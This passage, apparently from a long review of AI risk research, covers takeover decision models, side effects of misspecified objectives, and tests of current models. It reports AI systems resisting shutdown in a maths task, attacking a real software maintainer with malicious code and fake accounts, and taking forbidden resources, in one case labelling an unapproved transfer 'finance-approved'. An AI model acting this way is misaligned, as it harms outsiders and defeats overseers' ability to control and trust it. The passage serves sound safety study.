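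Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt instead leads to shutdown, the machine needs at least a 51 per cent chance of success for trying to be worthwhile, even when trying has no other downside. If people were ten times less likely to shut it down, cooperating would be worth about 91 units and the machine would need a 92 per cent chance. The drawback is that people would get this safety by leaving a misaligned machine running.

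Saklakov also proves that if the machine loses nothing by attacking, no stable peace exists, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. In practice, neither side would know the other's incentives so exactly. The result still describes a real trap, because a higher chance of shutdown makes cooperation worth less to the machine.

### States that don't destroy their rivals

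Cappelen and colleagues cited conflicting goals as a reason to doubt that alignment would save humanity. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) replies by comparing AI systems with nation-states. States plan for the long term, look after some people at the expense of others, and often come into conflict. Nobody would infer from these facts alone that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Anyone making that case would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

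Instrumental convergence doesn't supply such a mechanism either, because an agent can need some power without wanting ever more of it. Svarc argues that to conclude that AI would destroy humanity, one has to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power would be the system's best way to achieve them on balance, even if doing so destroyed humanity. This standard is right because it compares takeover with the alternatives.

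In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of foreigners. But they argue that states also deter each other, that deterrence works only between parties of roughly comparable strength, and that humanity may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than itself. They also consider states a serious danger over the thousands of years they are asking about. An arrangement with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year has about a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within a thousand years.

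History supports the point about deterrence. Colonial powers destroyed many societies that could not hit back, while nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided all-out war. The comparison is therefore most reassuring for the period when people, with whatever AI systems remain on their side, can still seriously damage an attacker.

Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems may live under hostile conditions. People might constantly delete them and replace them with better models, take the product of their work and frustrate most of their goals. In the decision rule, this treatment lowers *C*. People can change how they treat AI systems, so the argument supports treating them better at least as much as it supports expecting a catastrophe.

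A system has other reasons to cooperate. Zador's point that people might retaliate applies to takeover as well as to a coffee robot. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that people would fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among those they didn't. War brings losses even for the winner, so trade may be a less damaging way for a system to benefit from human work. One reader of Carlsmith's framework similarly argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and lawfully buy an enormous number of them, without risking everything on a war.

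### The price of cooperation

How much people would have to offer a system to keep it from attempting a takeover depends on how fast its satisfaction grows with its resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a misaligned system that has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and always values twice the resources twice as much. People would have to offer this system more than half the universe.

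Now suppose that extra resources matter less and less to the system, so that it values wealth of *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

The whole universe is worth almost exactly 1 to the system, so an attempt to seize it with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is worth just over 0.5, so the system cooperates. If its aversion to risk were 10,000 times weaker, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, which a company could still afford to pay for a very capable worker.

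No promised payment will deter a system that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. If it sees a 52 per cent chance of success and a 51 per cent chance of payment, it will attack whatever people promise. Forethought therefore recommends offering deals to systems that aren't yet sure of success. In return, these systems could reveal their own misalignment or help align their successors. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes the related proposal that developers satisfy a system's unintended but modest desire, so that it has less reason to work against them. Shulman suggested much the same in 2010.

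Developers may not be able to rely on getting such systems. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, while the newer GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Most of the newest models were similar. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 even more so, with very high rates of refusal.

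These results are weak evidence about takeover. The newer models seem to answer by calculating averages, which a model can do without wanting tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train the trait directly. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the formula above, and trained four open models to act like that character. When they changed the format of the decisions, the best versions of two models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on worked examples. On the other two models, the worked examples did as well or better. One model became too cautious and turned down good bets near the intended threshold. All four also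 developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards. Developers can evidently influence this trait, but not yet as precisely as the $394 calculation might suggest.

### When takeover becomes easier

The case for expecting takeover gets stronger as capability grows. As *p* approaches 1, the value of failure drops out of the decision rule, and the system attempts takeover if *S* − *k* > *C*. Deterrence then no longer works, and only the system's aversion to the means, or its already being nearly as well off as it could be, could stop it from trying. Tarsney's result that almost every agent would want absolute power if it could have it applies to this extreme and leaves out any dislike of seeking power.

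Goals without a limit make the second protection very weak. A machine with the goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible, over all future time, would compare a few data centres with a galaxy, so its *C* would be tiny beside its *S*. But Carlsmith regards the assumption of such distant goals as a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies want systems that can run a project for a year, which is a reason to expect goals that extend over the coming year, but not over the next billion. A system with a one-year goal might still seek to take over if it could do so quickly.

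*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that trying to disempower humanity would have expected costs, and that a system would refrain if those costs outweighed the benefits. It still treats takeover by a misaligned system as a risk to take seriously. The two positions are consistent because the first doesn't predict how large the costs and benefits would be.

Systems might also act together and succeed where each would fail alone, but a coalition has to divide what it wins. Suppose ten systems with different goals would share the world equally, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. If controlling the whole world is worth 1 to each system, success as a group is worth 0.1. A system that already gets 0.1 from cooperating with people gains nothing by joining, even if victory is certain. Copies of one model that share a goal are a more worrying coalition because they have nothing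 to divide. Systems with modest goals are also more worrying, because a tenth of the world might satisfy them almost completely. They need little from people in return for cooperating, but for the same reason they are easy to recruit if victory looks certain.

Cappelen and colleagues consider whether a world with many powerful systems would be safer than a world with one. If any given system has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with a single system. In a large population, about a fifth of the systems would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, humanity might be assured of about a fifth of the resources. That looks much better, but the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway, and alignment might make systems weaker. The calculation also assumes that each system's alignment is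 independent of the others', but copies or close relatives of one model may all be misaligned together.

### What humanity would lose

"Disempowerment" covers outcomes of very different severity. Bales distinguishes power over somebody, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, which is the ability to achieve a broad range of ends. Instrumental convergence concerns the second kind, which one party can gain without another losing any, as with the friends in Tarsney's pizza example. So people don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it.

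He then distinguishes three ways people could lose out. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation removes their ability to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or the company of others. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops. Somebody could suffer one of these without the others. For example, an AI system that grew rich and employed people might have great power over them without ruining their daily lives.

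The worse outcomes depend largely on a system's goals. A system asked whether to buy a particular share in the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation. One that has the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, may treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales calls these narrowly and broadly scoped goals, and considers it an open question which kind advanced systems will have. He allows that many systems with narrow goals could together strip people of resources, even if none of them aimed to.

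Even a system that wanted power over people might want it only for a while. It couldn't get that power while it was too weak, and once it was strong enough, it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Power over people would be worth having only between those two stages, and Bales doubts that there must be a stage in between. A system past that stage could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they need, even if it didn't care what they did.

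In another of his cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and continue to live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people could retaliate with weapons destructive enough to deter conquest. Humanity would lose nearly all its influence over the future, even though people's daily lives might be no worse.

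Carlsmith assigned a probability of 95 per cent to his premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In Bales's galactic case, whether the premise holds depends on what the AI systems build. If they filled the galaxy with paperclips, they would destroy Earth's potential even if everyone on Earth were content, but it would be strange to say that if they filled it with thriving minds.

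## Damage to things the objective leaves out

A system can do enormous harm by working hard towards an objective that omits something people value, if damaging that thing helps it make progress. It can do this without weighing takeover against cooperation or seeking power over anyone.

### Paperclips, tumours and pollution

The best-known example is the paperclip machine, which Bostrom described in 2003. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people without hostility, because its objective counts only paperclips and people use land and matter that could become paperclips. The example still relies on instrumental convergence, because the machine gathers vast resources to meet its goal.

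Russell's cancer example relies on it much less. In that example, a system gives everybody tumours because mass trials are the fastest way to find a cure. In the passage Thorstad quotes, speed matters because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, which is about nine million deaths a year. But the designers' objective measured the days until a cure and left out those deaths. If it had counted cancer deaths instead, giving tumours to eight billion people would have scored terribly.

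In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell compared the damage a system does to things its objective doesn't mention with what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory run for profit will pollute the air if pollution costs it nothing. He said governments can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. It is much harder to put a price on the damage when software manipulates what people want or believe, so he proposed that systems should avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear.

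LeCun drew a more hopeful lesson from companies. Societies have used laws to shape the aims of companies and governments for thousands of years, and he expected machines to be easier to shape because designers can change their objectives directly. He conceded that the law sometimes fails, which he considered a more immediate existential threat than AI. Both men have a point, since people often correct for costs that an objective leaves out, but only after somebody has noticed the damage, measured it and gained enough power over the polluter to charge for it.

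### When improving some things ruins the rest

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions this damage has no limit. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on a shared budget, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. People give a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

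The result is that the robot eventually pushes human welfare below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. This is true wherever the world started, whichever attributes the objective covers and whatever method the robot uses. The first condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that changing the world further and further in any one direction eventually becomes either impossible or bad for people. The second condition holds, for example, if the benefits and costs of the attributes add up, each unit of an attribute has at least some minimum cost, and what people gain from an attribute per unit of budget shrinks towards zero as they get more of that attribute.

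The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. The site's value is the sum of all four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The system then continues until the first two are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero, for a total of 14.1. The objective improves throughout, so anyone watching only that would miss the decline. The system stops at zero because negative values, once squared, would also use up resources.

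A version of the cancer case with two variables shows how the loss can become unlimited. Let *x* be progress towards a cure and *w* the welfare of everybody else, with *x* + *w* at most 4. People value the two according to

*U* = 2 − e^(−*x*) − e^(−*w*),

so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Welfare can fall below zero because the system can do worse than neglect people. It can use their bodies as laboratories, which releases still more resources for research. The objective counts only *x*.

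| Progress, *x* | Welfare, *w* | What the objective records | What people get, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | 6 | −5.39 |
| 9 | −5 | 9 | −146.41 |

People are right to be pleased with the system up to the second row. By the third row, they have lost everything they gained, and after that things get worse without limit.

### Removing the conditions

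The disaster doesn't happen if something reliably stops welfare, *w*, from falling below 1. The system then ends at *x* = 3 and *w* = 1, where *U* is 1.58, well above the 0.98 that people started with. Laws against experimenting on people without their consent are meant to set such a minimum, and they work as long as the system can't evade them.

Separate budgets also remove the problem. If research and welfare each have four units that can't be transferred to the other, the system raises *x* to 4 and has no reason to change *w*, so *U* reaches 1.96. Likewise, paperclips and people compete for the same matter only if the machine can reach the matter that people use.

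The formal condition about directions of change fails if people value progress and welfare equally and without diminishing returns, so that *U* = *x* + *w*. Each unit of welfare lost is then offset by a unit of progress gained, and the total stays at 4. This removes the disaster from the model, but nobody thinks that enough medical progress would compensate for making everyone ill.

Designers could also put welfare into the objective, and here the form of the term matters more than its weight. If the system maximises *x* + 0.5*w*, moving a unit from welfare to research gains 1 and loses 0.5, so the system never stops moving units, even though the objective includes everything people care about. If the objective instead has the same form as *U* but gives the welfare term only a hundredth of its proper weight, the system stops at *x* = 4.3 and *w* = −0.3, where *U* is 0.63. People are somewhat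 worse off than at the start, but far better off than in the last row of the table. A safeguard term can therefore be badly weighted and still prevent a catastrophe, provided that the penalty grows quickly enough as welfare falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour letting people revise the objective as the work proceeds. At the start of the example, a unit of progress is worth far more than a unit of welfare, so people would ask for a cure. At *x* = 2 and *w* = 2, a unit of each is worth the same, and people would tell the robot to stop. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't destroy resources needlessly, and doesn't prevent people from changing its objective. Because of the last condition, the remedy depends on solving the coffee robot's problem first.

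### How much designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that judge only outcomes, which let designers reward a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one. Developers can instead judge actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate people, but that limits the system to methods people already know.

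Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be safe here because it couldn't get its changes accepted. The researchers accept that designers can correct any particular failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

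In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *s* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* the chance of safety that people demand, and *a* the chance that any given outcome is one the agent could actually bring about. The objective must then contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits of information about what people want. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, people demand an even chance of safety and *a* is one in a billion, the minimum is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it concerns what people value. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that designers would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody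 has measured these quantities, and the conclusion depends on them.

The number of examples a system needs also depends on how far it can generalise from each one. The basic theorem assumes that learning how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation would help enough. But a general rule against harming people to finish a task covers groups of outcomes that have little else in common. A system that had learned this rule and cared about it would need far fewer examples.

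Their last theorem is more encouraging. It shows that, however little information an objective is allowed to contain, there is one that leaves people better off if designers limit how hard the agent pursues it, provided that some of the agent's safe default strategies are better than others. This fits the table, where people do best if the system stops at the second row. In practice, developers usually release a model with fixed settings that isn't explicitly maximising anything, and they can revise an objective as they learn more. Marklund and colleagues leave open when either approach is safe.

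### Penalties for side effects

If designers can't list everything people value, they might penalise an AI for large changes of any kind. This requires a baseline, a version of the world to compare the changed one with. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed using the world as it would be if the AI had never existed. But undoing good work brings the world closer to that baseline, so a system that cures a patient who would otherwise have died could reduce its penalty by letting the patient die afterwards.

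Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises a system for making situations harder to reach. It compares how easily the system could reach each possible situation from its current state and from a baseline. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability, with increases counted as zero. In the version they favoured, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing at its latest step, so the penalty gives the system no reason to undo a cure it has already carried out.

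Suppose a robot can be on either side of a room that contains a vase, and the vase can be whole or broken. The robot can reach all four situations while the vase is whole, but only two after the vase breaks. If a situation scores 1 when the robot can reach it and 0 when it can't, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2/4, or 0.5, and there is no penalty for walking across the room. The method fails when the robot locks everybody else out of the room and keeps the key, because it measures only what the robot can reach. The people outside have lost the use of the room, but the robot can still reach every situation it could reach before, with an extra step to unlock the door, so the penalty is close to zero.

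Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019, penalizes gains in a system's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. Designers give the system extra goals that it never pursues. Before each action, the system estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after taking the action and after doing nothing for that step. The penalty is proportional to the average absolute difference between the two estimates.

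This can deter the coffee robot from disabling its off switch. Suppose the extra goals are other errands, each with the same 1 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off first. Disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of completing any of them from 0.99 to 1, so the average difference is 0.01, which is also the most it could gain on the coffee errand. If the penalty carries a weight above 1, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. This holds at any chance of shutdown, because the penalty grows with the possible gain. Armstrong later described a way round the penalty. The robot could build a second machine to do its work and limit its own abilities so that they stay at the baseline. Its extra goals would then be about as achievable as before, even if the second machine transformed the world.

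### Limits that a system might infer

LeCun's reply, that designers would add safeguard terms, is more convincing if the designers don't have to think of every term. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's objective to a contract, because the lawyers who write contracts can't foresee everything either. A removal firm's contract doesn't have to forbid knocking down a wall to get a sofa out, because law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Thorstad thinks capable language models already do this, and cites GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours as an example.

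That example shows how a model answers when asked about a harmful plan. Better evidence would come from long, difficult tasks in which a harmful shortcut is available and nobody has mentioned the people it would hurt. The system would have to avoid the shortcut because of the harm, not just because it looked difficult. It would also have to do so when it didn't suspect a test, and more capable systems would have to be at least as reliable. An accident in 2026 led researchers to run something close to this experiment.

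### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

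UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted. In its first account of the incident, AISI acknowledged that its test design had contributed to some degree, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

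During the exercise, the model had called the people it was attacking simulated, which suggests a simple mistake. To check whether better information would have prevented the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident in an offline simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task, but even after 16 it still attacked in every run.

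This counts against the idea that a capable system will respect limits because it can infer them. Mythos 5 correctly inferred the limit in a separate conversation but didn't act on it. An explicit instruction worked much better. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That favours stated safeguards over inferred ones, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Developers would also normally put such an instruction in the task itself, not in the summary.

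Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They suspect the motive was to complete the task, but say this is hard to establish. The evidence comes mostly from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

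### Mechanism or mistake

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises, each offering a similar route through an outsider's software. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
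| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column helps to distinguish a system that lacks a value from one that made a mistake. If a system gives no weight to outsiders, only difficulty or the risk of failure should stop it from harming them. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited those reasons, so GPT-5.5's clean record may partly reflect a lack of ability. The other five mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, which shows that they could recognise these considerations while working, not only when asked.

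Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, as one would expect if developers can supply a missing value through training. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could be hurt.

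The incident resembles Russell's scenario in that the model pursued a measured goal at the expense of people the goal didn't mention. The theorem about unlimited damage fits the incident poorly, because a system can finish retrieving one piece of data. There is also no sign that Mythos 5 sought lasting influence over the project it attacked. As in the cancer story, the people it acted against were a means to finishing the task.

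Some other incidents have a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes such an instruction can attack real systems by mistake, even if it cares about the people who own them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely and found nothing else as severe. Such incidents are evidently rare across the company's testing, but the search didn't measure how often a model takes a harmful shortcut when one is available.

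In the three replays where Mythos 5 attacked, its summary included an instruction not to. A gap in the objective can explain at most part of this, because somebody had already thought of that limit. Adding more terms to an objective would do little for a system that treated them as obstacles to get round.

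## Shutdown resistance and resource-taking in tests of current models

The exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked an outsider was meant to test something else. Other researchers have designed experiments to find out when a model will resist shutdown, or take resources it has no right to, to finish a task. They change one condition at a time and measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it can do.

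### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to keep answering problems after that point.

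Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives figures for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished lowered its rate only to 67 per cent, but giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent.

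Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. This is worrying because developers normally put their rules there. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

Thorstad doesn't think these results support fears of catastrophe. He argues that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, that the study covered a single task, and that most of the problem comes from Grok 4. He is right about the first two points, but the third is less convincing because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 when nobody had told them not to.

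He also relies on a replication. After Palisade's early results came out in 2025, a Google DeepMind team rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these rates of immediate compliance.

| What the user's message told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
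| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and shutdown means that a newer model replaces it | 100% |

The team counted any action other than compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7 per cent figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Unlike earlier versions, the message that gave shutdown priority also explained how to comply, and that explanation may account for some of the improvement. With the same message, neither o3 nor o4-mini resisted in any of its 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown notice came only after they had handed in their answers.

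Gemini's written reasoning suggested another explanation. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. That share rose to 89 per cent when the user's message had warned it to expect a notice. One of the investigators compared Gemini to an escape-room player who is told that picking up the key will end the game. The player may well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

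Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence that models value their own survival. It did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and it found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own wording, even in the rebuilt version of the experiment.

### Narrow and general self-preservation

During a dispute in the comments under the DeepMind post, one of the investigators distinguished two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general kind, training has made the model try to avoid shutdown regardless of its task. The investigator thought the narrow kind explained everything in the experiment.

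A critic replied that the narrow kind was the whole worry. If a model works out afresh in each session that staying on helps with its current task, it will resist across many tasks without any lasting wish to survive. The critic added that explicit instructions may stop one such behaviour, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The investigator answered that if people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also tell it that obeying its creators comes first. The critic predicted that such a general instruction wouldn't have stopped the resistance in the maths test. The investigator agreed, but blamed the model's confusion about what the user wanted.

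Russell's coffee robot shows the narrow kind, so the maths test supports his mechanism. The instruction works like LeCun's safeguard term. A clear priority was enough here because the developers knew exactly which behaviour to rule out. Another commenter asked for a test in which the competing goal comes from training instead of the prompt, and a member of the team expected stronger resistance in that case.

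### Seven tasks with a tempting shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how often models take such shortcuts in ordinary office work. It gives an AI agent seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud credits are about to run out, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, a company is about to end a training run to save money, and the agent could interfere with the controls that will stop the run. The other five involve a financial audit, a queue for computing time, a software release during maintenance, an analysis on a machine that will soon shut down, and customer support over several shifts.

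They ran each task three times on each of ten models under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Each row below covers 210 runs, with counts calculated from the totals and differences that the study reports.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
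| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical, with existential language added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Comparing a useful shortcut with a useless one tests whether models take the shortcut because it helps. If they took it out of habit, or because the tool was available, they would have used it about as often in both conditions. Permission was the same in both, but they used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. This is good evidence for a modest form of goal pursuit, in which a model takes a step because it serves the task. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that models with very different final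 goals would take the same steps.

Comparing a permitted shortcut with a forbidden one tests whether rules restrain the models. Forbidding the shortcut reduced the number of cases from 17 to 4, so the rules had some effect. The 86 cases behind the headline figure include 18 in which the shortcut was permitted, and an agent that uses a permitted shortcut is just solving a problem. Without the two conditions that permitted it, the rate is 68 in 1,260, or 5.4 per cent.

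Models broke the rules much more often when there was no permitted way to finish the task. Blocking the official route increased the number of cases in which they took the forbidden shortcut from 4 to 37, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. In the coffee model, this is like raising the chance of shutdown to 1, so that a robot that leaves the switch alone never delivers anything. Even then, models took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, though in some of the other runs they may have lacked the skill to get past the blockage.

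Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2 per cent of their runs overall, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases. The estimated gap between the Gemini models and the rest is 14.8 percentage points, but its size is uncertain with so few tasks and models. Resampling both gives a range from 3 to 28 points.

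A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 of the cases as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules or a document stating the limits. On the cloud-credit task, for example, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both used every permitted saving and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash called an unapproved transfer "finance-approved".

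Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. They repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the route was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18. With the third remedy, reporting the block counts as finishing the task, so a model no longer has to choose between failing and breaking a rule.

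### Tests of a hidden agenda

A model that breaks a rule to finish somebody's task may have no aims of its own. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing a goal the user doesn't share. They built four realistic settings in which an agent could protect itself, gather resources or guard its goals. According to Elstner, one of the researchers, scheming rates were close to zero under ordinary prompts, and the highest was 3 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting.

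Prompts the team designed to encourage independence and ambition could produce high rates of the behaviour, but text from the prompts of real commercial agents rarely did. The behaviour was also fragile, since removing a single tool could lower the rate from 59 to 7 per cent. More oversight sometimes raised the rate, by as much as 25 percentage points, whereas a careful schemer would be expected to hold back when oversight increased. The high rates therefore look more like a reaction to wording and circumstances than a settled plan.

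In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the software that Google uses for its own alignment research, rather than in an invented company. The tests were honeypots, or traps that offer an attractive opportunity to misbehave. While doing the work, the models could weaken safeguards, including software that monitors models like them. They didn't scheme unless a prompt encouraged it.

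A null result is informative only if the test can detect scheming. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers checked this by giving models a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and some of the models then attempted sabotage. Without a hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only under two of the ten prompts that encouraged independence.

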